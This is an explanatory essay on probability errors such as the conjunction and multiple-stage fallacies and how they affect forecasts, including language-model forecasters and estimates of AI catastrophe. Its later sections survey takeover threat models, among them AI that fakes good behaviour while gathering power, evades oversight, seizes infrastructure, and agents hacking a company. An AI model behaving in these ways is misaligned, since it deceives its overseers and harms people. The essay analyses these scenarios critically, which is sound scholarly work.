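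People with relevant expertise still made the error. Among graduate students who had taken several statistics courses, 36% made it when they rated both statements about Linda. Doctors did worse than these students, even though their problems were medical. One problem concerned a patient with a blood clot in the lung, which typically causes shortness of breath and very rarely causes partial paralysis. Across five such problems, an average of 91% of the doctors ranked the rare symptom and a typical one together as more likely than the rare symptom alone.

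Tversky and Kahneman also offered students $25 if a sequence they chose came up in rolls of a die with four green faces and two red ones. The options included red-green-red-red-red and the same sequence with an extra green at the start. The shorter sequence is the better bet because the longer one can't appear without it. But 65% of the 125 students who played for real money chose the longer one, apparently because its share of greens was closer to the two-thirds expected from the die.

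In forecasts, the error most likely comes from confusing conditional probability with joint probability. Suppose an invasion of Poland had a 1% chance, and a break in relations had a 30% chance if the invasion happened. The joint probability would be 0.3%. But readers of the scenario naturally ask how likely the break would be after an invasion, and Tversky and Kahneman think the high answer raises their estimate of the whole scenario. Readers probably don't confuse the two probabilities completely. In a question about men's health, people who made the error estimated on average that 45% of men were over 55 and had had a heart attack, while another group estimated that 59% of men over 55 had had one.

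This makes a detailed scenario a poor guide to probability. A lawyer who fills gaps in the evidence with guesses about the motive may make her case more convincing, but each guess can only lower the probability that the whole story is true. Similarly, a writer may persuade readers that a war is likely by describing exactly how each condition for it could be met.

### Seven draws in a row

People can overestimate the probability of a chain of likely events even when the events aren't presented as a story. In *On the subjective probability of compound events*, Bar-Hillel (1973) had people choose which of two events to bet on. The events involved drawing marbles from a bag and putting each one back before the next draw.

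| Event | Share of red marbles in the bag | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Red on all seven draws | 90% | 0.48 |
| Red on a single draw | 50% | 0.50 |
| Red at least once in seven draws | 10% | 0.52 |

Most people preferred betting on seven reds in a row to betting on the single draw, and preferred the single draw to at least one red in seven draws. In both comparisons they chose the less probable event. The probabilities differ only slightly, so these choices barely reduced their chance of winning, but a person who couldn't tell the probabilities apart would have had no reason to prefer the worse bet.

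Bar-Hillel concluded that people start from the probability of a single step when they judge the whole, and adjust it too little. If that probability is 0.9, they know that seven draws must be less likely than one, but they do not lower their estimate enough. If it is 0.1, they do not raise it enough. People make a similar error in arithmetic. High school students who had five seconds to estimate 1 × 2 × 3 × 4 × 5 × 6 × 7 × 8 gave a median answer of 512, and those who saw the numbers in descending order gave a median of 2,250. The correct answer is 40,320, so both groups stayed much too close to the first few products.

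Suppose a project has seven independent steps, each with a 0.9 probability of success. Someone who makes the error Bar-Hillel described will think the project is more likely than not to succeed, although its probability of success is only 0.48. She will also think it unlikely that any step will fail, although the probability of at least one failure is 0.52. Her two judgments are consistent, because the project succeeds exactly when no step fails, but both are wrong. The probability of success falls further as steps are added. With twenty such steps it is only 0.12, even though each step still seems likely to succeed.

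Experience with the individual events does not correct this overestimation. *Exploring the Overestimation of Conjunctive Probabilities* (Nilsson, Rieskamp and Jenny, 2013) reports an experiment in which people with more of this experience gave estimates for the combinations that rose and fell more closely with the true probabilities, but were still too high by as much as before. A planner with long experience of permits and tunnels may therefore be good at telling which of two projects is more likely to finish on time, and still be too optimistic about both.

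The multiple-stage fallacy leads to the opposite error, an estimate that is too low. Bar-Hillel's participants knew the probability of each draw but did not multiply them. Nate Silver did multiply, but he had to guess the probability of each stage. A forecaster who judges a long plan as a whole is therefore likely to be too confident, and she can overcorrect if she breaks it into stages.

### Listing the ways something could happen

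The Istanbul forecasters may have given the break in relations a low probability because nobody had reminded them how it could happen. Tversky and Koehler (1994) explain effects of this kind in *Support Theory* by proposing that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events instead of to the events themselves. "Death from an accident" and "death from a car crash, drowning, electrocution or any other accident" cover the same deaths, but people usually give the longer description a higher probability. Tversky and Koehler call such itemizing "unpacking".

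According to the theory, a person who compares a claim A with its alternative B weighs the support she can think of for each:

judged probability of A = support for A / (support for A + support for B)

Suppose a forecaster's support is 2 for "the metro line will open late" and 8 for "it will open on time", so she judges the probability of a late opening to be 2/10, or 0.2. If "late" is replaced with "late because of the permit, the tunnel, a strike or anything else", her support for it might double to 4. Her judged probability then rises to 4/12, or about 0.33, although she has learned nothing new. Unpacking the ways the line could open on time would lower it again.

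This also explains why separate estimates often add up to more than 100%. A person who considers four candidates for a job one at a time compares each with a vague "somebody else", and gives that alternative too little support. When there are only two possibilities, the theory implies that the two judgments add up to exactly 100%. However, *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment*, by Idson, Krantz and colleagues, reports experiments in which such pairs added up to more than 100% in some cases and less in others.

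Unpacking can make a forecast better or worse. If the forecaster had forgotten that a strike could delay the metro, her higher estimate after unpacking may well be the better one. But the estimate can rise just as much when the list contains only causes she had already considered. One safeguard is to list the ways the line could open on time in as much detail as the ways it could open late. If the estimate shifts back and forth with each list, it depends more on the wording than on the evidence.

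### Is the error only a matter of wording?

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer argued that many of these errors come from how psychologists ask questions. In *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky*, Collins describes Gigerenzer's claim that biases can be "made to disappear" by asking about frequencies, such as how many people out of 100, instead of probabilities.

Tversky and Kahneman's own results from 1983 partly support him. They asked students what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were both over 55 and had had one. Of the students, 65% gave the second group a higher percentage than the first. Only 25% made this error when asked "how many" of 100 men were in each group, and 11% when they also had to estimate how many of the men were over 55. Counting people probably makes it easier to see that the second group is part of the first.

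In a 1999 study, Gigerenzer and Ralph Hertwig asked how many of 200 women like Linda were bank tellers, and how many were bank tellers and active in the feminist movement, and the error disappeared. But Kahneman and Tversky had already pointed out in 1996 that participants who see both questions can notice that the second number can't be larger than the first, and answer accordingly. When they gave the two questions to separate groups, the average estimate was higher for feminist bank tellers than for bank tellers, even though the questions asked for frequencies.

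In 1997 Hertwig objected to the word "and" in Kahneman and Tversky's question. In "we invited friends and colleagues", the guests are everyone who is either a friend or a colleague, so "bank tellers and active feminists" might mean members of either group. He asked students in Munich about 1,000 women like Linda. On average they estimated 132 bank tellers and 337 "bank tellers and active feminists", but 125 "bank tellers who are active in the feminist movement". Nearly a third of those who judged the "and" version asked the experimenter what it meant.

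Hertwig and Kahneman agreed to settle the dispute with joint experiments, and the psychologist Barbara Mellers acted as arbiter and collected the data. Their 2001 paper, *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?*, compared "bank tellers and feminists" with "bank tellers and are feminists". Hertwig expected people to read the second wording correctly. Different groups judged each description. The experiments also varied how many unrelated descriptions, such as "high school teachers", people judged alongside it. In 2021 Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues, in *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias*, repeated the test online with 1,032 people, using hypotheses and an analysis plan published beforehand. The table gives people's average estimates of how many out of 100 women like Linda fit each description.

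| Description | Joint test, one unrelated item | Joint test, none | Joint test, five | 2021 test, none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank tellers | 24.6 | 21.4 | 14.3 | 9.9 |
| Bank tellers and feminists | 39.9 | 30.4 | 26.4 | 18.8 |
| Bank tellers and are feminists | 40.2 | 21.8 | 22.8 | 19.6 |

In the joint experiments, Hertwig's wording removed the error only when there were no unrelated items, and Hertwig and Kahneman still interpreted the results differently. The 2021 test also had no unrelated items, but people estimated about twice as many feminist bank tellers as bank tellers with either wording. It had about 250 people in each group, compared with fewer than 100 in the corresponding joint experiment, so it is good evidence that the ambiguity of "and" does not explain the Linda result.

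The paper did not find the error in every case, however. Participants also read about James, a rebellious college dropout from a bohemian family, and estimated how many men like him were Republicans, or both Republicans and artists. Their estimates were slightly lower for the combination than for Republicans alone. The joint experiments had also given mixed results for James. Mellers and colleagues suspected that his description was less likely to produce the error because people's estimates for artists and Republicans were closer together than those for feminists and bank tellers.

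In *Explaining High Conjunction Fallacy Rates*, Costello and Watts (2017) note that the error occurs in 80% or more of judgments about some events and very rarely in judgments about others. Tversky and Kahneman also acknowledged that they chose their problems to produce it. The 85% figure for Linda is therefore a poor guide to how often a forecaster will make the mistake. The error also occurs outside written descriptions of people. When Ludwin-Peery, Bramley and colleagues showed 60 people videos of physical scenes and asked how probable certain events were, the participants consistently rated two events together as more likely than one of them alone.

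Gigerenzer's advice is useful even though his objection doesn't explain away the error. A forecaster can ask in how many of 100 futures a war breaks out, and in how many of those it follows an invasion. She has to ask both questions, but in ordinary work she may see only one scenario, as the Istanbul forecasters did.

### Do language models follow the rules?

Researchers test language models for the same kind of error by asking a model several related questions and comparing the answers. They can do this at once, without waiting to see what happens. Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, built a benchmark of such tests. Four of its rules, where F is the probability the model gives, are:

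- F(P) + F(not P) = 1;
- F(P) = F(Q) if P and Q are two ways of saying the same thing;
- F(P) ≤ F(Q) if P guarantees Q;
- F(P) + F(Q) = F(P and Q) + F(P or Q).

The averages from Istanbul break the third rule, since an invasion and a suspension together guarantee a suspension. The fourth rule would not always catch this mistake. For example, a model might give P and Q 0.3 each, "P and Q" 0.4 and "P or Q" 0.2. Both sides of the rule add up to 0.6, so the model satisfies it despite rating the combination above its parts. The benchmark therefore needs several rules, and it also includes checks on conditional probabilities.

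Lee, Yang and colleagues (2025) write in *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* that many reports have found language models poor at this. For instance, if a candidate is sure to lose at some point, the probabilities of losing by April and of losing later must add up to 100%, but the models' answers often did not. The reports date from 2024 and 2025, and newer models may be more consistent.

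A model can be consistent and still be inaccurate. A program that answers 0.5 to every question satisfies all four rules above, though its answers carry no information. It would fail a test of the chain rule, because 0.5 for P and 0.5 for Q given P imply 0.25 for both together, not 0.5. But a more elaborate program could pass every test and still give badly wrong probabilities, just as a person can make Bar-Hillel's error about both success and failure without contradicting herself.

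The usual measure of accuracy for such forecasts is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better, and always answering 0.5 gives a score of 0.25. Suppose a model gives one candidate in a two-person race a 0.7 probability of winning and the other 0.5, which is inconsistent because the two add up to 1.2. If the first candidate wins, the errors are 0.3 and 0.5, and the average score is 0.17, which is better than the 0.25 from a consistent forecast of 0.5 for each.

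Removing the inconsistency would still have helped. Lowering both figures by 0.1, to 0.6 and 0.4, improves the score from 0.17 to 0.16 if the first candidate wins, and from 0.37 to 0.36 if the other wins. The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that for any inconsistent set of forecasts, some consistent set has a better total Brier score whatever happens. The improvement can be small, as it is here, and leave most of a forecaster's error in place.

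For comparison, Lee and colleagues report that in a test in the summer of 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then a leading model, scored 0.122, the median forecast of a group of ordinary people scored 0.121, and expert forecasters scored 0.096. The model thus forecast about as well as the group of ordinary people, at a time when researchers were still finding contradictions in language models' answers.

Lee and colleagues also describe a case where attention to consistency seems to have improved accuracy. The forecasting site Metaculus held a tournament for AI systems in the last quarter of 2024, and the winner had its model consider related possibilities along with the one in the question. If the question was whether the economy would first shrink in the fall, for example, the winner also asked its model about the summer and the winter. We can't tell from one tournament how much of the winner's lead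 came from this. But the method fits support theory, because a model that must also assign probability to the other seasons is less likely to assign too much to the fall.

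## What have forecasts of AI concluded from lists of conditions?

Forecasters who multiply the probabilities of necessary conditions have put the probability of an AI catastrophe anywhere from a tiny fraction of 1% to near certainty. They disagree about both the probabilities and whether to list the conditions necessary for catastrophe or for survival. A longer list makes catastrophe look less likely in the first case and more likely in the second.

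### Ten conditions for transformative AI by 2043

In 2023 Open Philanthropy, an American grantmaking organization, held an essay contest about the future of AI. One question was how likely artificial general intelligence (AGI) was to be developed by 2043. The organizers used "AGI" to mean AI that people could quickly and affordably train to do nearly all valuable tasks at roughly human cost or less. The judges' own probabilities ranged from about 10% to about 45%.

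Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely*, argued that the judges' probability estimates were far too high. They read the definition strictly, so neither an expensive superhuman system nor a cheap one that could do only some jobs would count. They listed ten conditions and estimated the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones held.

| Condition | Probability given the earlier ones | Probability of getting this far |
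|---|---|---|
| Algorithms for transformative AGI | 0.60 | 0.600 |
| A way for AGI to learn faster than humans | 0.40 | 0.240 |
| Running costs below $25 an hour for one person's work | 0.16 | 0.038 |
| Cheap, good robots in large numbers | 0.60 | 0.023 |
| A huge increase in chip and power production | 0.46 | 0.011 |
| No derailment by regulation | 0.70 | 0.0074 |
| No derailment by delays that AI itself causes | 0.90 | 0.0067 |
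| No derailment by war | 0.70 | 0.0047 |
| No derailment by pandemics | 0.90 | 0.0042 |
| No derailment by a severe depression | 0.95 | 0.0040 |

The result is 0.4%. The first five conditions alone bring the probability down to about 1.1%, so the five possible derailments matter less than their number suggests.

The lowest figure, 0.16 for running costs, comes from a comparison with the brain. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimated that a brain performs 10²⁰ to 10²¹ operations a second, and gave an 80% probability that AGI would need within four orders of magnitude of that. They thought the computers of 2023 were about five orders of magnitude less cost-efficient than brains and would improve by at most about two. AGI would then be cheap enough only if it needed at most about a thousandth of a brain's computation. A bell curve with their 80% range gives this a probability of about 17%, close to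 their figure.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders themselves acknowledged that multiplying ten probabilities is "almost fated to produce low odds". For the product to reach 10%, the ten probabilities would need a geometric mean of about 0.79, and for 50%, about 0.93. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders therefore checked whether they had overlooked routes to AGI or failed to condition their probabilities properly, two of the errors behind the multiple-stage fallacy. They argued that their steps were generic enough to cover most routes, except for the assumption that AGI would run on ordinary transistors. As examples of conditioning, they expected that in a world on the way to AGI, companies would build chip factories much faster than today, but the risk of war and of strict regulation would also be higher.

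That is a better defense than most forecasters offer, since the adjustments go in both directions. But it leaves a problem, because the amount of computation AGI needs is unknown and affects both the running costs and the number of chips that companies would have to make. If AGI is cheap to run, it probably needs little computation, and then the probability of 0.46 for chip production looks low. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders said that manufacturing would be easy if AGI needed only about 100,000 silicon wafers. Their 0.46 may already allow for this, but a mistake about computation would still make two of their ten figures wrong in the same direction.

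As of late 2026, AI systems have become so much better at programming, mathematics and long tasks that the estimate of 0.6 for the algorithms looks too low. The 0.4 for fast learning probably does too, because developers now train models on large numbers of practice problems in parallel, which is roughly the kind of new method that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders thought fast learning would require.

Later evidence has weakened the forecast's comparison with the brain more than its other arguments. A language model that uses 100 billion parameters at a time performs about 200 billion operations for each token (a word or fragment of a word). At 100 tokens a second, that is 2 × 10¹³ operations a second, at least five million times fewer than the forecast's estimate for a brain. A model ten times as large would still need at least 500,000 times fewer. These models already do a good deal of skilled work,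 which is evidence that AGI could need much less computation than a brain performs. However, they are not transformative AGI, which may need far more computation than they do.

Suppose the first two conditions each have a probability of 0.9 and the condition on running costs has a probability of 0.8. The product rises from 0.4% to about 6.7%. If the probability for chip production also rises to 0.8, because AGI needs fewer chips, the product is about 11.7%. These values are only illustrative, but they bring the forecast into the judges' range without changing the probabilities for robots, regulation and war, which are still open questions.

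### Carlsmith's six premises

Lists like this can also lead to probabilities that are low but alarming. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) examined the fear that people will lose control of AI systems that seek power. He considered systems that make plans, understand what power would let them do, and outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as science or military strategy. He defined an existential catastrophe as an event that drastically reduces how good humanity's future could be. His six premises all concern the period up to 2070.

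| Premise | Probability given the earlier ones | Probability that this premise is the first to fail |
|---|---|---|
| People can build such systems at an acceptable cost | 0.65 | 0.350 |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 0.80 | 0.130 |
| Safe systems are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to use | 0.40 | 0.312 |
| Some systems in use seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 0.65 | 0.073 |
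| They permanently disempower nearly all of humanity | 0.40 | 0.081 |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 0.95 | 0.003 |

The six probabilities multiply to about 5%. The last column, calculated from Carlsmith's figures, breaks down the other 95%. On these figures, there is about a one-third chance that nobody can build such systems by 2070, and nearly a one-third chance that people can build them and have reason to, but making them safe is not so hard.

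Carlsmith gave the third premise 0.40 because he expected ordinary testing to reveal many problems before anyone used a system, unless the system hid them. He also noted that developers would have to worry about lawsuits, regulation and their own safety. He gave disempowerment 0.40 because $1 trillion of damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, is far short of the loss of all human control. He added a percentage point or two for catastrophes that don't fit his premises, such as scientists building a dangerous system out of curiosity when there was no strong incentive to build it.

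In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his estimate to more than 10%. Greater confidence in the first premise, that people can build the systems, would not explain the whole increase. Even if that premise were certain, the product would be only 7.9% with the others unchanged. So he must have given higher probabilities to later premises, or to routes to the outcome that the list leaves out.

He had warned that the numbers were unstable. His central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and the considerations he had in mind, and when he tried low and high values for every premise, the product ranged from about 1% to about 40%. With six premises, the product varies much more than the individual probabilities do. A probability of 0.46 for every premise gives about 1%, and 0.86 gives about 40%.

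Carlsmith knew about the multiple-stage fallacy, so he compressed his argument into three premises to test whether the number of premises was lowering his answer. He gave 0.65 to people being able to build the systems, 0.35 to safe ones being much harder to build, and 0.20 to the unsafe ones causing an existential catastrophe. The product is 4.6%, compared with 5.1% for the six-premise version. The three-premise answer should be at least as high as the six-premise one, because every future that satisfies all six premises also satisfies the three, but the gap is too small to matter given how rough the estimates are. The test is also weaker than it looks because Carlsmith, as he conceded, was already used to thinking in terms of the six premises.

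Reviewers of the report disagreed with him in both directions. The philosopher David Thorstad put the risk at about 0.00002%, and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, put it at more than 77%. If each reviewer had given all six premises the same probability, it would be about 8% for Thorstad and about 96% for Soares, so adjusting for the length of the list could not reconcile their views.

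### Which events get multiplied

Soares also objected to the form of the argument. He considers the risk disjunctive, meaning that several things have to go right for humanity to survive, and any one failure is enough for disaster. On this view, Carlsmith's list has the structure backwards, because it makes disaster depend on six things all going wrong.

Carlsmith had already accepted part of this, writing that his premises give only a lower bound on the probability of catastrophe, since one could happen even if some of them were false. But he thought that some conclusions do depend on many premises, and that a forecaster who doesn't list them may hide this dependence rather than avoid it. He also said he would be much less worried, at least for the next half-century, if he learned that even one of his premises was false, which suggests that he considered each one nearly necessary.

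The structure can matter more than the numbers. An online essay, *The Basic Case For Doom*, has four premises: people create superintelligence, it pursues long-range goals, its makers fail to give it the goals they intended, and the result is human extinction or something about as terrible. With a probability of 1/2 for each, catastrophe has a probability of 1/16. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) uses four probabilities too, but arranges them differently. Transformative AI has to arrive (p₁) and take over (p₂), after which there are two ways for the takeover to end in extinction or permanent disempowerment (p₃ and p₄):

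P(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

The second term counts only futures in which the first way has not happened, so no future is counted twice. If all four probabilities are 1/2, the result is 3/16. On Soares's view, the four probabilities would be those of four separate dangers, any of which would be fatal.

| What the four probabilities of 1/2 describe | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Four things that must all go wrong | 6% |
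| Two things that must go wrong, followed by either of two others | 19% |
| Four things, any one of which is enough for catastrophe | 94% |

With consistent estimates, both lists give the same probability of catastrophe. But the preference for middling probabilities produces 6% with one list and 94% with the other. Soares's structure alone therefore doesn't make catastrophe likely. If survival requires four things and each has a 0.99 probability given the ones before it, humanity has about a 96% chance of surviving.

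The online essay's own figures are 0.5 for superintelligence within ten years and 0.6, 0.3 and 0.7 for the remaining premises. These multiply to about 6%, as four probabilities of 1/2 would. It concludes that catastrophe is far from guaranteed but likely enough to take seriously. This inference is much better than inferring certainty from positive probabilities, but it too needs more support than the essay provides. The essay asks readers to consider each premise separately and notice that none is absurd. But a premise with a probability of 0.1 isn't absurd either, and four such probabilities multiply to 1 in 10,000. And if readers judge each premise separately instead of conditional on the earlier ones, four probabilities of 1/2 are compatible with any joint probability from zero to 1/2.

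A commenter on the essay objected that the third premise treats alignment as all or nothing. The commenter argued that nobody expects engineers to solve car safety once and for all, and that a commercial AI system must already be partly aligned or customers would not use it. Another commenter replied that a system can fake good behavior while it gathers power, so its commercial success is little proof that it is aligned.

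The reply is fair, but the objection shows that the list is ambiguous. If "failing to align AI" includes small errors, failure is very likely, but it is much less likely to be fatal than if the phrase covers only severe errors, which are less likely. A forecaster could reasonably give the last two premises probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 on the first reading, or 0.3 and 0.7 on the second, with nearly the same product. Combining 0.9 from the first reading with 0.7 from the second would be a mistake, because it gives a product about three times too high.

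### Four ways to survive

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026), in *AI Survival Stories*, start from survival. They describe four ways in which humanity could avoid destruction by AI:

- in a technical plateau, scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful;
- in a cultural plateau, humanity bans the research that would make it so;
- under alignment, extremely powerful AI exists but its goals keep it from destroying humanity;
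- under oversight, people can reliably detect and disable any system that has the goal of destroying humanity.

Any one of these is enough, so destruction requires all four to fail. The philosophers compare the four to layers of Swiss cheese, where a danger gets through only if the holes line up. To calculate the probability of destruction, they multiply the probabilities that each one fails, given that the ones before it have failed. They do this with the probabilities that several imaginary people might assign.

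| | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Probability of destruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 6% |
| Believer in alignment | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 22% |
| Believer in a cultural plateau | 0.05 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 48% |
| Pessimist | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 66% |

The pessimist's probability of destruction is 6,561 times the strong optimist's, but the paper mistakenly describes this as the ratio between their probabilities of survival. Those are 34% and 99.99%, which differ only by a factor of about three. The correction matters because multiplying probabilities of failure makes a small probability of destruction extremely sensitive to the inputs, while a probability of survival that is already high cannot rise much further.

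Cappelen and colleagues argue that the risk is at least 5% on any reasonable view. If someone thinks there is an 80% chance that one of the plateaus saves humanity, extremely powerful AI has a 20% chance of emerging. To keep the risk below 5%, she must also believe that alignment or oversight has more than a 75% chance of succeeding. They consider this view overconfident. A ban would need worldwide agreement even though each country would gain from breaking it, the goals of powerful AI could conflict with human goals over scarce resources, and every method of oversight relies on something fallible, such as a human supervisor or a switch.

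Much of their pessimism about oversight depends on their choice to consider a few thousand years. Over that time, they argue, even small risks accumulate, and new abilities will sometimes outpace the methods for controlling them. This is the argument from repetition, which works only if the risks don't fall fast enough. The philosophers give reasons to expect trouble, since developers who have made one system safe will be tempted to build a stronger one. But their argument applies much less to the next fifty years, so their figures can't be compared directly with Carlsmith's.

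In a commentary, the philosopher Leonard Dung doubts that the paper's four stories cover every way to survive. His example is a world with many superhuman AI systems, none of which shares human goals or answers to human overseers. They might still leave humanity alone because any system that tried to take over would face resistance from the rest. Cappelen and colleagues treat this as an extreme case of oversight and expect such a standoff to break down eventually.

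One could also make the list complete by adding a fifth story, "anything else that saves us". Dung answers that this doesn't solve the problem in practice, because a possibility the forecaster has never considered cannot influence her estimate, even if a category's wording includes it. He concludes that lists of survival stories tend to make the risk look too high, while lists of ways to be destroyed tend to make it look too low. He proposes using both, the first for an upper bound on the risk and the second for a lower bound.

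The proposal is useful mainly as a check on the estimates, since at least one must be wrong if the lower bound exceeds the upper bound. For instance, Carlsmith's 5% by 2070 is inconsistent with the strong optimist's 0.01% over several thousand years, unless most of what Carlsmith counts as catastrophe falls outside the philosophers' definition of destruction. But the two figures are bounds only if the forecaster has judged the listed stories correctly. Someone who assigns a 10% probability to a far-fetched route to extinction gets a "lower bound" that may be well above the true probability.

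### Fault trees

A single diagram can include both kinds of list. Engineers use fault trees, which start from an accident and work back to the events that could combine to cause it. An AND gate means that all the events below it must occur, and an OR gate means that any one of them is enough. Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, drew an early tree of this kind for AI that improves itself until it far surpasses humans. A catastrophe in their model needs six conditions:

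- superintelligence is possible by this route;
- people build an AI able to start the process;
- attempts to contain it fail;
- attempts to give it safe goals fail;
- it doesn't develop safe goals by itself;
- nothing deters it from acting on unsafe ones.

Four of the six conditions are failures of something that could have saved humanity, so the tree is almost a list of ways humanity could survive. Below this level, a condition can have several possible causes. For example, many different projects could build the first such AI, and any one of them would satisfy the condition. Multiplying a few probabilities goes wrong most easily at this level. If three projects each build a superintelligence and each has an independent 0.9 probability of containing it, the probability that all three succeed is about 0.73. A forecaster who assumed there would be only one superintelligence would have used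 0.9.

Barrett and Baum gave no probabilities, because they considered many of the values too uncertain to estimate without much more research. The tree can still show which safeguards would block a catastrophe and which would close only one route to it, but without numbers it is less useful for decisions. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) similarly criticizes descriptive work on catastrophic AI risks as hard to use for setting priorities among safeguards or deciding how much risk to accept.

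Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, decline to estimate a probability of extinction and argue against multiplying one universal set of factors, such as an AI's capability, autonomy and access to the outside world. A person who misuses AI can do great harm with a system that has little autonomy, so autonomy is a necessary condition on only some routes to catastrophe. They also require a separate explanation for every step from a first failure to an irreversible outcome, as the RAND study did when it examined how AI could reach the last survivors. That is good advice for anyone who does multiply probabilities, because evidence that AI can cause a serious accident may raise the probability of the first step without changing those of the later steps.

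### "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"

Yudkowsky and Soares reach a far more confident conclusion in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like current methods, it will kill everyone. They don't claim that someone will certainly build it, and they campaign for an international ban.

This makes their position less extreme than it may sound, and different from Yampolskiy's forecast of near-certain destruction. If the probability that someone builds superintelligence is 50%, and the probability of catastrophe if they do is 95%, then the probability of catastrophe from this cause is about 48%. A ban that cut the probability of building it to 10% would reduce the probability of catastrophe to below 10%. As with Chalmers's defeaters, leaving human choices out of the main claim makes it easier to see what depends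 on them.

*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) reconstructs the book's argument as four claims that must all hold. One of them is that current techniques can reach superintelligence at all. Readers need this claim to decide how urgent the matter is, but it adds nothing to the conditional, which already supposes that someone has succeeded. The near certainty has to come from claims about what happens afterwards:

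1. Developers train AI systems instead of designing them part by part, so they cannot choose what a superintelligence will end up wanting.
2. A world arranged to suit what it wants would have no place for people.
3. People would lose a conflict with it.
4. The first failure of this kind is final, and nobody gets a usable warning before it.

For the four claims to give the conclusion a probability of 0.95, their conditional probabilities would have to average about 0.987. The reviewer who put the overall risk at 2.6% gave a 0.9 probability that superintelligence would be built, so his probability of catastrophe if someone builds it is about 2.9%. He agreed that such an AI could probably defeat humanity, giving that claim a probability of 0.8. Nearly all the disagreement is about whether training and later methods would fail to give the AI acceptable goals, and whether people would notice the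 failure in time.

Critics who expect training to work can point to existing systems, which mostly do what their users ask. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that a system's good behavior while it is too weak to take over is little evidence of how it would behave once it could. They argue that developers can correct a weak system many times, but their methods have to work on the first system strong enough to take over, because they could not correct a failure there.

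That is a strong reason to distrust simple extrapolation but a weaker reason for certainty, because the step from weak to strong systems may be gradual. Carlsmith thinks it plausible that AI systems will steal money or seize infrastructure in increasingly severe failures that people still manage to contain. Such failures could lead to product recalls, new laws and international agreements. He points out that nuclear accidents reduced the use of nuclear power in some countries, and that people have refrained from cloning humans mainly for ethical reasons. But he also says this correction could fail, because AI might improve too quickly for people to learn from its failures, competitors might overtake anyone who was cautious, or a system might behave well for years until seizing power was worth the risk.

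This summer, a swarm of AI agents hacked into another company, which gave people a warning of a kind. That is evidence against the strongest version of the fourth claim, but it doesn't show whether people will respond well enough or whether a more capable system would give itself away.

Yudkowsky and Soares would object to treating their case as a chain of doubtful steps. They distinguish between hard and easy predictions. Anyone can predict that an ice cube in hot water will melt, even though nobody can predict where each molecule will go. They think we can likewise foresee that a superintelligence would defeat humanity, even though nobody can foresee how.

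The comparison is structurally sound because finding fault with one story about viruses or robots does little to weaken a conclusion that many paths lead to. It best supports the third claim, since a far more capable opponent has many ways to win, and gives less support to the first and second. People have watched ice melt countless times and understand why it does, but nobody has trained a superintelligence. Someone could accept that a superintelligence would win any conflict, give a 0.6 probability to its having goals that lead to one, and arrive at an overall probability near 60%, which is a terrible risk but not a near certainty.

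### Does a "nontrivial" probability need evidence?

Many people who deny that an AI catastrophe is nearly certain still say that its probability is "nontrivial", and that this is enough to justify precautions. The philosophers Richard Chappell and David Thorstad have argued over whether people can call the probability nontrivial without new evidence. Chappell thinks that when the stakes are high, a possibility deserves a nontrivial probability unless there are strong grounds for dismissing it. Thorstad thinks this lets people assume what they ought to show, and that anyone who wants others to give a large claim about the future more than a tiny probability should give them evidence for it.

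Chappell's side can cite Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg's point about flawed arguments. If an argument for dismissing the risk has a 1% chance of being flawed, and catastrophe has a 1% probability in that case, the overall probability of catastrophe is at least one in 10,000.

But the second 1% in that calculation is itself a nontrivial probability, and Thorstad can ask what justifies it. He can also point out that we can't be this generous to every dramatic hypothesis, because a hundred incompatible stories about humanity's future at 5% each would add up to 500%. Most detailed stories must therefore start with low probabilities, and being unable to refute one is not a reason to raise its probability.

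How much this counts against a forecast of AI depends on how specific the forecast is. Carlsmith had a similar worry that his six premises describe a very specific way for things to go and that visions of this kind are usually wrong. The claim that AI causes some catastrophe by some route is much less specific and can reasonably start with a higher probability. Even so, ignorance is no reason to choose 5% over 0.1%. A forecaster who assigns a premise a probability of 0.4 needs reasons, such as how AI systems behave in tests or how companies have treated other dangerous products, and should expect to lower it if those reasons turn out to be poor.

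Cappelen and colleagues try to shift the burden of proof to those who doubt the risk by asking them to explain how humanity will survive. *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle* (2025) describes this as assuming that powerful AI will destroy humanity and then looking for the outcomes that save it. Dung thinks that neither side may treat its view as the default. He is right when the aim is to estimate a probability, because assigning the burden of proof provides no evidence about what will happen. A government may still require developers to show that their systems are safe before releasing them. This policy places the burden of uncertainty on developers, and it can be reasonable even when the probability of disaster is low.

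The case for precaution never needed certainty. A precaution is worth its cost if it lowers the expected loss by more than it costs:

probability of disaster × share of the risk removed × size of the loss > cost of the precaution

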